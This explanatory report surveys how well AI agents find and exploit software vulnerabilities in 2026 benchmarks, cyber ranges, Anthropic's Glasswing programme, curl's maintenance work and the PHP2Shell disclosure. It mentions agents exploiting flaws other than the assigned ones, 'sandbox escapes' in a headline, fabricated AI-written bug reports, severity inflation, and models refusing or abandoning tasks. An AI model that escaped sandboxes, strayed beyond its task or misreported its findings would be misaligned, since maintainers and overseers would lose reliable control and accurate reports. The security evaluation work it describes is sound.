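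Many of the tasks were not especially hard. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63 flaws in Zhang and colleagues' laboratory runs. Claude Code, a general programming agent, patched 33 when the researchers gave it an input that triggered each flaw. Its model was already outdated by the time of the final. The researchers conclude that a system that reliably applied such basic methods would have finished in the top three. No human team worked on the same tasks, so the results can't show how the systems compare with experts.

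### CyberGym and ExploitGym

CyberGym is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. It consists of 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects. The agent has to write an input that triggers each flaw, which usually means making the program crash. In June 2026 LLM Stats, a site that collects scores, listed Mythos Preview at 83.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81.8%. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reports 85.6% for a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI made for security work.

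CyberGym scores are so high and so close together that they are little help in judging which model is better. The research group Epoch AI points out that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, although the tests available when it came out hardly showed this.

ExploitGym tests whether an agent can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. The agent starts with a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, which is the point where CyberGym's tasks end. The 898 tasks come from real flaws in ordinary programs, V8, and the Linux kernel. To show that it has broken in, the agent must retrieve a secret that can be read only with unauthorized access. A second model then checks the record of the attempt to see whether the agent used the flaw it was given.

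Wang and colleagues gave each agent two hours per task with the usual defences off, then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on.

| Model | Working exploits, defences off | Still successful with defences on | Average cost per task attempted, defences off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | $34.55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | $25.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | $21.76 |
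| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | $9.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | $3.40 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | $6.39 |

GPT-5.5 cost about $260 per working exploit, counting failed attempts. Standard defences stopped most but not all of the attacks. Lack of skill only partly explains some low scores. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often decided early that a flaw could not be exploited and gave up, and GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds.

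The figures also leave out some successful break-ins. GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret in 210 tasks, but in 90 of them it used a different flaw from the one assigned. Usually the agent had found a more useful flaw nearby. Occasionally it abandoned the assigned flaw as useless and searched the program for another. Wang and colleagues excluded these cases because they wanted to measure how dangerous a particular flaw was, although an attacker could use any flaw that works.

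GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has public weights, so anyone can run it without a company's safeguards. In the first half of 2026, it could trigger 68.7% of the known flaws in CyberGym but wrote working exploits for only four of the 898 in ExploitGym. These tests can't show how long this gap between triggering and exploiting flaws will last, and leading models have improved a great deal since. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI's later model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym.

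That figure is hard to compare with the table. Wang and colleagues report 120 exploits for GPT-5.5, or 13.4% of the tasks, but Machine Heart reports 25.95% for the same model in OpenAI's results. A longer time limit, a better harness or a looser definition of success could each explain much of the difference. If OpenAI tested both models the same way, the score rose from about 26% for GPT-5.5 to 42% for GPT-6 Astra, a smaller rise than from 13% to 42%.

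### ExploitBench and the problem of familiar flaws

ExploitBench is smaller than ExploitGym, with 41 flaws in V8, but it leaves every normal defence switched on. The agent also receives the official patch, so its position is like that of an attacker who studies a published fix to attack machines whose owners haven't installed it, as Calif did with the FreeBSD flaw. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for each of these flaws, which gives some idea of how hard the task is for people.

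Lee and Brumley avoided using a language model as a judge because they considered it biased and inaccurate. Their automatic checks use random numbers that change with each attempt, so an agent can't pass by printing the expected answer. Wang and colleagues trusted model judges more, but used them only to decide which flaw an exploit had used, after the secret had proved that the break-in worked. In 58 cases labelled by human experts, one judge agreed with the experts every time and the other agreed 56 times.

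In May 2026, the eight publicly available models could nearly always reach the faulty code, and they often caused a crash. GPT-5.5 was the only one of them to run its own code in V8, which it did for one flaw and only with OpenAI's own harness. Mythos Preview, which was not public, did so for 18 of the 41 flaws.

GPT-6 Astra later scored 100%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on noze's company blog, notes that the model scored 39.0% when OpenAI then tried it on a version of the test rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months.

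One possible reason for the gap is that the model's training data included the older flaws or discussions of them. The rebuilt test may also contain harder flaws, and nobody has published a comparison that would separate the two explanations. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain all the progress. The V8 flaw that GPT-5.4 exploited became known only after OpenAI had finished collecting the model's training data, and most ExploitGym flaws have no widely published exploit that a model could have learned. The 39% figure is more useful for a security team worried about newly discovered flaws.

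### The UK's cyber ranges

Finding a way into one program is only part of an attack on an organisation. The intruder usually also has to steal passwords, move between machines and gain more privileges. A cyber range is a simulated network where people or AI agents can practise such attacks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all of them, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

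The designers of both ranges left a way in for the attacker to find, but Zero Energy has no deliberate way in. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps. The network follows many recommended security practices, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

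*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, typically needing 15.4 hours and $168 of model use. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The agents formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

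This test is more realistic than The Last Ones because it has no planted route, and real companies don't plan their own weaknesses either. But a range often has no security team to spot intruders and shut them out, and a 15-hour attack would give such a team plenty of time to respond. These models also seem to be weak at avoiding detection. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test of single skills by the security company Irregular, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks and 52% on evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 51%, so nearly all the improvement was in network attacks.

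Testers disagree somewhat about how well the models cope with strong defences. OpenAI calls a model's cyber capability "Critical" if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. According to Constantin, AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached this level. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Both findings can be true, since a network that follows many good practices may still be easier to attack than Irregular's hardest targets. Together, they mean that success in Zero Energy does not prove that the model can break into every well-run network.

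### Safeguards and model versions

AISI turned off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks, and Wang and colleagues did the same wherever they could. This is the right choice for measuring a model's capability, but the scores don't measure what an ordinary customer can do with it. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the ExploitGym tasks with OpenAI's usual filters on, the filters blocked it before it took any action in 88.2% of cases. In the rest, it only explored its environment.

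*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic's two newest releases are one model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but organisations have to apply for access to Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessor at finding vulnerabilities. The model behind Fable 5.2 has the same skill, but Fable 5.2's safeguards limit how far the public can use that skill.

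Model versions with the same name can also differ. Epoch AI says this partly explains an argument over whether Mythos Preview was overhyped. Some sceptics had judged an earlier version, and assessments changed once testers had tried the April version.

### How much depends on the harness, time and money

A good harness can make up for a weaker model. In April 2026 researchers built a system of several cooperating agents around a mid-range model with public weights, and it found ten zero-days in Chrome. Google confirmed that two were critical flaws that let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. SANS, which trains security staff, attributes most of the result to the harness and concludes that Mythos mainly makes such searches easier for people who don't want to build one.

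The ExploitGym results suggest that an agent's success depends heavily on the model, not only on the harness. Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and GLM-5.1 scored between four and 157 in the same harness, Claude Code, though Mythos Preview had some extra instructions. Lee and Brumley also compared models in the same plain harness, and Mythos Preview was far ahead there too. They found that coaching an agent mid-task helped some models and hurt others. Specialised harnesses may matter more for searching a huge program such as Chrome, where somebody has to decide where to look, than for exploiting a flaw whose location is known.

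Extra time helps some models much more than others. When Wang and colleagues raised the time limit from two hours to six, Opus 4.6 found almost all of its roughly 15 exploits in the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still finding new ones at the end. A two-hour test therefore underestimates what a patient attacker could achieve with the stronger model.

Using several models helps too. Mythos Preview exploited 56 flaws that no other model did, and GPT-5.5 exploited 26 that no other model did. Together, the models exploited 239 flaws when the six-hour runs are included, about 50% more than the best single model exploited in two hours.

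Researchers also disagree about how to set a fair limit. Lee and Brumley gave every agent 300 turns, each consisting of some thinking and one use of a tool. They argue that a time limit penalises models whose provider is slow that day, and that a spending limit penalises expensive models. A turn limit allows a fair comparison of skill, but a company choosing between an agent and a penetration tester needs to know about time and money, so the cost figures from Zero Energy may be more useful to it.

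Small budgets are already enough for some serious attacks. Help Net Security describes a test in which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 100 publicly known flaws in the Linux kernel. The model picked out 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Skilled people have typically needed days or weeks for such work.

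### Comparisons with people

Most of these tests have no human baseline. An exception is a December 2025 study led by Justin Lin at Stanford University, in which ten security professionals and several AI agents attacked the same live university network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of the vulnerabilities it reported were valid. One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 an hour for a professional.

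ARTEMIS could investigate many computers at once, a great advantage on a network of this size. But it raised more false alarms than the people did, and it had trouble with programs that require clicking through windows and menus. Agents with a simpler harness did worse than most of the professionals. With only ten people, the ranking depends a lot on who happened to take part. The models in the study are also a year old, so agents can probably do more now.

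ARTEMIS competed against people instead of helping them. To measure how much AI helps, researchers would have to give the same task to two similar groups, one with an AI system and one without, and do this separately for novices and experts. The benchmarks above don't make this comparison, but they give some indication of how much AI could help novices. If an agent can complete a task alone, a novice who can use it without safeguards gains a great deal, since they only have to ask. That was roughly the situation in Zero Energy.

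Experts probably gain most on tasks that an agent can't quite finish. Wang and colleagues warn that skilled attackers could complete an agent's partial exploit themselves. ExploitGym scores a partial exploit as a failure, so a model with a low score could still help an expert.

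## Large-scale AI searches of real software

Researchers who run a controlled test can check an agent's answers because they know where the flaw is or have hidden a secret for the agent to retrieve. When an agent searches software in daily use, nobody has a complete list of flaws to check its reports against. Somebody has to triage each report and then repair the real flaws without breaking something else.

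The most detailed public record of this work comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. About 50 partner organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software, and Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outsiders can follow only the open-source part, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own products without telling anyone (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026).

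### From finding to patch

By 22 May, the model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in the open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly at six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those rated high or critical. Anthropic reports that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating. Nearly a third of the real flaws were less serious than the model's rating indicated.

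Anthropic used the second percentage to estimate how many serious flaws the 6,202 findings contained:

6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870

The company's figure of "nearly 3,900" assumes that the 4,450 unassessed findings would hold up as well as the 1,752 already assessed by people. That would be reasonable if the assessors had picked findings at random, but Anthropic gives priority to the most severe ones. If the assessors started with the most alarming or best-supported cases, the rest will probably hold up less well.

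The calculation also counts every finding as a separate flaw, and Anthropic later discovered many duplicates among its own findings. Both problems make the estimate too high. But the estimate also leaves out any serious flaws among the 16,817 findings that the model rated lower.

Far fewer flaws had reached maintainers. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws, of which maintainers had patched 75 (14%). For 175 of the 530, the severity was only the model's own estimate, because some maintainers had asked for reports without waiting for a review. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws.

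One of the patched flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so a fake bank site would have looked genuine to its visitors.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it "weird" that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and suspected "something fishy about the data". He also objected that Anthropic wanted the public to trust its figures without seeing the details.

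Anthropic's update had already given three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that finders usually give maintainers to fix a flaw before publishing it. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had probably missed some patches. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

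To protect users, Anthropic withholds the details of a finding until its disclosure period ends. Meanwhile, it publishes a ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Once the details are published, anyone can check them against the fingerprint, so the company can't change a finding later without being noticed. But outsiders can't use a fingerprint to confirm that an unpublished finding is real, which was part of Schneier's complaint.

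Schneier also rejected the idea that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Benchmark results partly support him, since Mythos Preview barely beat GPT-5.5 at triggering known flaws, though it had a much clearer lead in writing exploits.

### The dispute over how many flaws have been fixed

Anthropic has since updated its figures several times, and Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, has tracked them. The table combines his counts with those on Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. Some of the May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message in which Coopersmith (2026) sent a copy of the dashboard's text to a security mailing list. The September figure for reports adds two categories from the ledger.

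| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings, mostly unchecked | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, divided the 202 fixed flaws by all 26,153 findings and got 0.8%. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) divided 217 fixed flaws by 37,966 findings and called the result "a staggering failure".

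This calculation is too harsh for two reasons. First, KIberblick compared the ledger with the dashboard and found that Anthropic knew of 629 patches, only 217 of which the ledger listed as "fixed". The ledger probably lags because Anthropic keeps most details of a finding hidden until its disclosure period ends. Second, most of the 37,966 findings are suspicions that nobody has checked or reported, so no maintainer could have fixed them.

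The share of reported flaws with a patch is a fairer measure. It rose from 6% in May to 12% in November, which is still low, but Anthropic had sent more than half of the reports in the previous two months.

VulnCheck also noticed that duplicates in the ledger had jumped from two to more than 1,600 since September, and took this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of the company's own findings. Other people do sometimes find flaws first. In September, Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

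Some of VulnCheck's criticism is justified. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the 6,376 findings that outside firms have reviewed are true positives, but those reviewed are only about 17% of the total. The true positives also include duplicates and flaws that the maintainer sees no reason to fix. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

The backlog has also grown. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its findings at its pace until then. By November, Anthropic had sent maintainers another 3,491 reports, but its models had produced another 14,947 findings.

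VulnCheck has linked 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published this year, and knows of attacks that used two of them. The low number of exploited flaws could mean that most are of little use to attackers, or that coordinated disclosure is preventing attacks as intended.

In October, Anthropic changed how it handles the open-source findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 findings and described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity". It launched OSS Scanner, a service that searches a project's code at its maintainers' request and leaves them to check the results. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted everything at once. This gets findings out faster, but the maintainers who must check them are often volunteers.

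### Mozilla and Cloudflare

Companies that search their own code have had an easier time. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla then found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities for a single release, Firefox 150.

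That is more than ten times as many, but the better model may not be the only reason, since Mozilla may also have searched more of the code or spent longer on it. The figure of 271 also doesn't show how many of the flaws were serious.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Both this result and the 271 Firefox fixes come from Anthropic's account of its partners' work, which includes no error rates for the model or the testers.

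Anthropic also sells Claude Security, a tool that scans companies' code and suggests fixes. Customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks, using a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 of Anthropic's findings by about the same date. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to who makes the repairs. A company can have its own programmers fix its code, whereas an open-source patch usually depends on volunteers and a private exchange of reports.

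### curl

The file-transfer program curl, one of the test targets in the AI Cyber Challenge, has an estimated 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. A small team maintains it. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has written for years about the reports the team receives, and his account changed completely in 2026.

The early AI-written reports were often made up. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides from October, examines one that named a function that did not exist, described a crash that did not happen, and included fabricated debugger output. A sender could produce such a report in moments and hope for a reward, while the maintainers had to spend time proving nothing was wrong. On 1 February 2026 curl closed its bug bounty, the programme that paid people for reporting vulnerabilities, and left HackerOne, the website that handled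 the reports.

The curl project returned to HackerOne in March and found that the reports had improved, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). By May the team was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and almost all of the invented reports had disappeared. About 15% to 16% of the reports now described a confirmed vulnerability, according to daily.dev's summary of the post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Many of the others described a genuine bug that an attacker couldn't use.

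Accurate reports take longer to handle than invented ones because maintainers have to confirm the claim, judge its severity, write a patch, work out which versions are affected and publish an explanation. Stenberg estimates that this takes hours to days per report. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) says that he was working more than ever before and that his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

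The 14 October release of curl fixed 22 vulnerabilities, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. One was curl's first high-severity flaw in three years. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with OSS Scanner, in code that people and programs had already searched many times. In rare circumstances, a malicious server could have used the flaw to run its own code on a computer that was uploading data.

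The maintainers have tried to limit their workload. In July they accepted no vulnerability reports, which Stenberg called possibly the project's best decision in a long while. No emergency came up, although he could not yet tell whether attackers had benefited. Since 26 October, people have had to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. This gives attackers a little more time to use those flaws, which Stenberg accepts in order to keep the team going.

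In November, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 findings in a single batch and rated 44 of them low and one medium. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner found something to fix in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but only 11% of the 45 were vulnerabilities. An AI company could therefore cite 91% and a maintainer 11% for the same batch, and both would be accurate. VulnCheck used an early count from this batch to question Anthropic's true-positive rate. The batch is weak evidence against that rate, because outside firms had not reviewed these findings and curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability. It is better evidence that the model still can't tell a bug from a security problem.

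curl's experience with Mythos Preview had been similar. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, reported in May that its first scan had turned up a single vulnerability. The scan had listed five as confirmed, but three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

### Google's bounty and the Linux Foundation survey

Some projects still receive invented and worthless reports. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty programme for open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. Google attributed the decision to a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It has promised an update in early 2027.

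This seems to contradict Stenberg's remark that the junk is practically gone. Part of the difference may be that Google was still offering rewards, which attract people who will send in anything a model produces, whereas curl had stopped paying in February. Google and curl may also count invalid reports differently, since a real bug with no effect on security could be invalid under a bounty's rules. In the meantime, Google directs researchers to other programmes, including one that pays for improvements to the security of its projects.

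Maintainers also have to review a growing number of proposed code changes. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. In projects with more than 50 contributors, maintainers estimated that nearly a third of proposed changes were low quality or AI-generated. They named burnout as their biggest worry. Three in four maintainers use AI tools to help check incoming changes.

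The survey did not cover vulnerability reports, and its estimate combines bad code changes with AI-written ones, which may be good. But the same few people usually handle both code changes and vulnerability reports, so poor code changes leave them less time for the reports.

### Which skills have become scarce

Searching a large program with a model now costs much less than checking the results. Stenberg's slides include an example from the company Contrast Security. A scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each, without fixing any, would take an engineer 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much as the scan.

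Much of the reviewer's job is to understand how people use the program and what an attacker can control. Many reports to curl describe a combination of options that causes an error but that no real application would use. In others, the error happens every time, so any developer would notice it long before an attacker could benefit. A model can demonstrate such an error, but somebody who knows the program has to decide whether it matters. The finding that curl's maintainers judged completely wrong included a proposed change to correct code that would have introduced the reported vulnerability.

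Judging severity takes similar knowledge. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Curl's serious flaw could have let an attacker run their own code, which is the worst kind of outcome. But the victim had to be uploading data to the attacker's server, and the attack depended on details of the computer's memory that vary between systems. Most attempts would only have caused a crash, so the curl team rated the flaw "high" rather than "critical". Stenberg explains that curl no longer uses the industry's standard severity scores and relies instead on its security team's combined knowledge.

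Duplicate reports have become a bigger problem because many people run similar models on the same code. For example, the security company AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw. OpenSSL's maintainers still had to recognise that Anthropic's report was a duplicate.

Writing a fix is often the quick part, according to Stenberg, but a hasty fix can solve only part of the problem. Whenever curl announces a set of fixes, researchers use AI to look for gaps in them and for similar mistakes elsewhere. A good fix may also fail to reach users. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses cases where developers fixed the development version of a program but not the released versions that people were running.

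### AI-written patches and proofs

AI companies have responded to the shortage by having their models write patches too. Several of OSS Scanner's findings for curl included a patch. Some of these patches were almost exactly right, but more often the maintainers had to work through a long report and write the fix themselves. This fits Endor Labs' result that an agent can keep a program working without making it secure. SecurityWeek reports that a person still has to approve every fix Claude Security suggests.

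Some groups do more of the work before they contact a maintainer. AISLE's AI tools and staff have found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than anyone else, and its employees have contributed several dozen changes to the code. Stenberg has nothing but praise for them. KIberblick, which runs a small search service, checks each finding before reporting it. It says that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, though Anthropic has far more findings. Poireault (2026) reports in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* that Lightwell, a project of the IBM-owned software company Red Hat, had repaired 400 open-source vulnerabilities by October.

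Anthropic has also set up a fund for open-source security, with $35 million in credits for using Claude. TNW (2026) reports that its grants will go towards patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs, and developing designs that rule out whole types of attack. The credits can fund more searching and more draft patches, but not maintainers' salaries. Stenberg would like the companies that depend on curl to fund more developers, though he doubts they will.

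In formal verification, somebody writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, rather than looking for flaws one at a time. A simple checking program confirms every step, so nobody has to trust the proof's author, and it doesn't matter much whether that was a person or a model. But these proofs take a lot of work to write. Proving the core of one small operating system, seL4, correct took 20 person-years.

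Language models could take over much of this work, because the checking program would catch any mistake in their proofs. For example, a model might prove that an image-reading library can't cause a memory error on any file up to a set size.

A proof of this kind could spare maintainers from investigating many reports, because they could dismiss any claim that contradicts it. But it covers only the chosen property under the stated conditions, so the proof in this example would not cover larger files. Memory errors also account for only some vulnerabilities. By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, and Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented 14 of them. A proof that rules out memory errors would probably have left most of the other 67 in place.

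## Cases of AI-assisted exploitation and emergency disclosure

curl's maintainers could stop accepting reports for a month because no emergency came up. The developers of PHP were less lucky in October 2026, when governments and companies took websites offline to wait for their patch. PHP is a programming language that runs behind the scenes on roughly 70% of websites whose server-side language is known, including Wikipedia and every WordPress site.

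### Two flaws in PHP

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes the two related code flaws behind the emergency, known as PHP2Shell. The first involved PHP's limit on the memory each visitor's request can use. If a request reached that limit at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. In the second, a fatal error could leave PHP pointing to memory from an earlier request, which a later request could then use. Under certain conditions, either flaw could let an outsider run code on the server without logging in. Both had a severity score of 9.2 out of 10.

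PHP's developers had known about part of the problem for two years. In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab audited PHP, and a developer fixing one of the bugs it found noticed the first signs of the memory-limit flaw. Nobody could show how an attacker would use it. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs, giving attackers a new way to crash servers, or forcing outside developers to change their extensions. The team worked by consensus and feared making the wrong choice, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

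News reports disagree about the age of the flaws. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, reports that they existed for decades, while Scribner (2026), in *Black October*, writes that they went undetected for more than a decade. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* refers to a "two-year-old bug". The first two figures come from the security company Wiz and refer to the age of the code. The Tom's Hardware figure is the time since PHP's developers noticed the memory-limit flaw, so Scribner's "undetected" is wrong for that flaw.

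*php2shell*, an account by Calif, the firm that proved the flaw was dangerous, covers earlier history. In 2004 the researcher Stefan Esser found another flaw involving PHP's memory limit. In 2020 a user reported that long variables could exhaust PHP's memory and leave temporary files behind, but the report got little attention. If that was the same problem, as Calif believes, the memory-limit flaw is at least six years old. Nobody seems to have noticed the other flaw before 2026.

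### Discovery and repair

Calif, which had used Claude to write an exploit for the FreeBSD flaw, began an audit of PHP on 30 July 2026. OpenAI funded the audit through Patch the Planet, its programme for open-source security. Calif did not expect to find anything critical, because others had already searched PHP extensively with AI. The PHP Foundation had arranged a scan with Claude Mythos earlier that year.

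Calif's researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*. They knew Esser's work well and based their questions to the model on it. Within days they had a way to take over a WordPress site, and they later found more reliable variants. Calif reported the problem to PHP on 11 August, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. Google-owned Wiz followed on 24 August. Its team worked separately from Calif, using GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Wiz's own software.

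The repair took another 71 days. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI attributes this to the major changes PHP's engine needed. PHP's developers worked through weekends and eventually around the clock. Meanwhile, nearly 100 companies and projects that distribute or host PHP were preparing for a joint release on 22 October.

### The leak

The secret held until the last few days. The table combines details from *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026), and *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026). Chainguard is a company that supplies ready-made software packages.

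| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | One of the original researchers tells Chainguard that something is coming in PHP, and Chainguard finds the flaw itself that night |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit PHP, and Chainguard receives the full details |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers spread online with a wrong release time and a wrong severity score of 10.0 |
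| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its exploit at work and deletes it, but copies spread |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes its repaired version of PHP |
| 21 October, about 14:00 | PHP releases the patches, a day earlier than planned |

Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, gave three reasons for publishing early: the company had found the flaw with little effort, much about the fix was already public, and other security companies had seen working attacks. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, denied the last point, writing that the companies had seen only people probing and trying. Barnes sides with Adermann, arguing that someone is always probing, so no embargo would last if probing were enough to end it.

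Lorenc's first reason is stronger than the disputed one. If Chainguard could find the flaw in a night after a vague tip, an attacker who had heard the rumours might do the same. But publishing early also made the flaw easier to find, because attackers could take apart Chainguard's version to study the fix while users of other versions waited another six hours for theirs.

OpenAI said that "to our knowledge, frontier AI found these vulnerabilities before attackers did". The attempt that Amazon recorded is consistent with this, because it came more than nine weeks after Calif's report. But it suggests that somebody had heard about the flaws, or found them independently, before the patches came out.

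### Sites offline and attempted attacks

The EU's cybersecurity agency CERT-EU and Britain's NCSC advised organisations to take systems offline. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments shut down hundreds of websites, while Scribner writes of dozens. Neither explains the figure. Wikipedia was among the sites that temporarily switched off some services.

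Many servers will stay vulnerable. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them with versions too old to receive a patch. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never be patched.

Cloudflare saw attempted attacks, but PHP's security team knew of no working exploit in circulation when the patches came out. Over the following days, James Pavur, a security researcher, struggled to find any report that named a hacked website. *Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com* (Pavur, 2026) describes how he then set up an unpatched PHP server, put the key to $500 in bitcoin on it, and invited anyone online to take the money.

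Visitors from about 20,000 internet addresses seriously engaged with the challenge during the ten hours for which Pavur had good records. In about 26 hours, only two people managed to run the program that could read the key, and only one of them got the key. The winner had tailored an exploit to that server. Pavur concluded that PHP2Shell was a real danger, but that unskilled attackers with AI could "not yet" exploit flaws of this kind.

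The experiment is better evidence for the first conclusion than for the second. Pavur could not tell how skilled the participants were or how many used a strong model. So many people attacked the cheap server at once that it kept crashing, which may have made some good attempts fail. A criminal would also have had more than a day to work.

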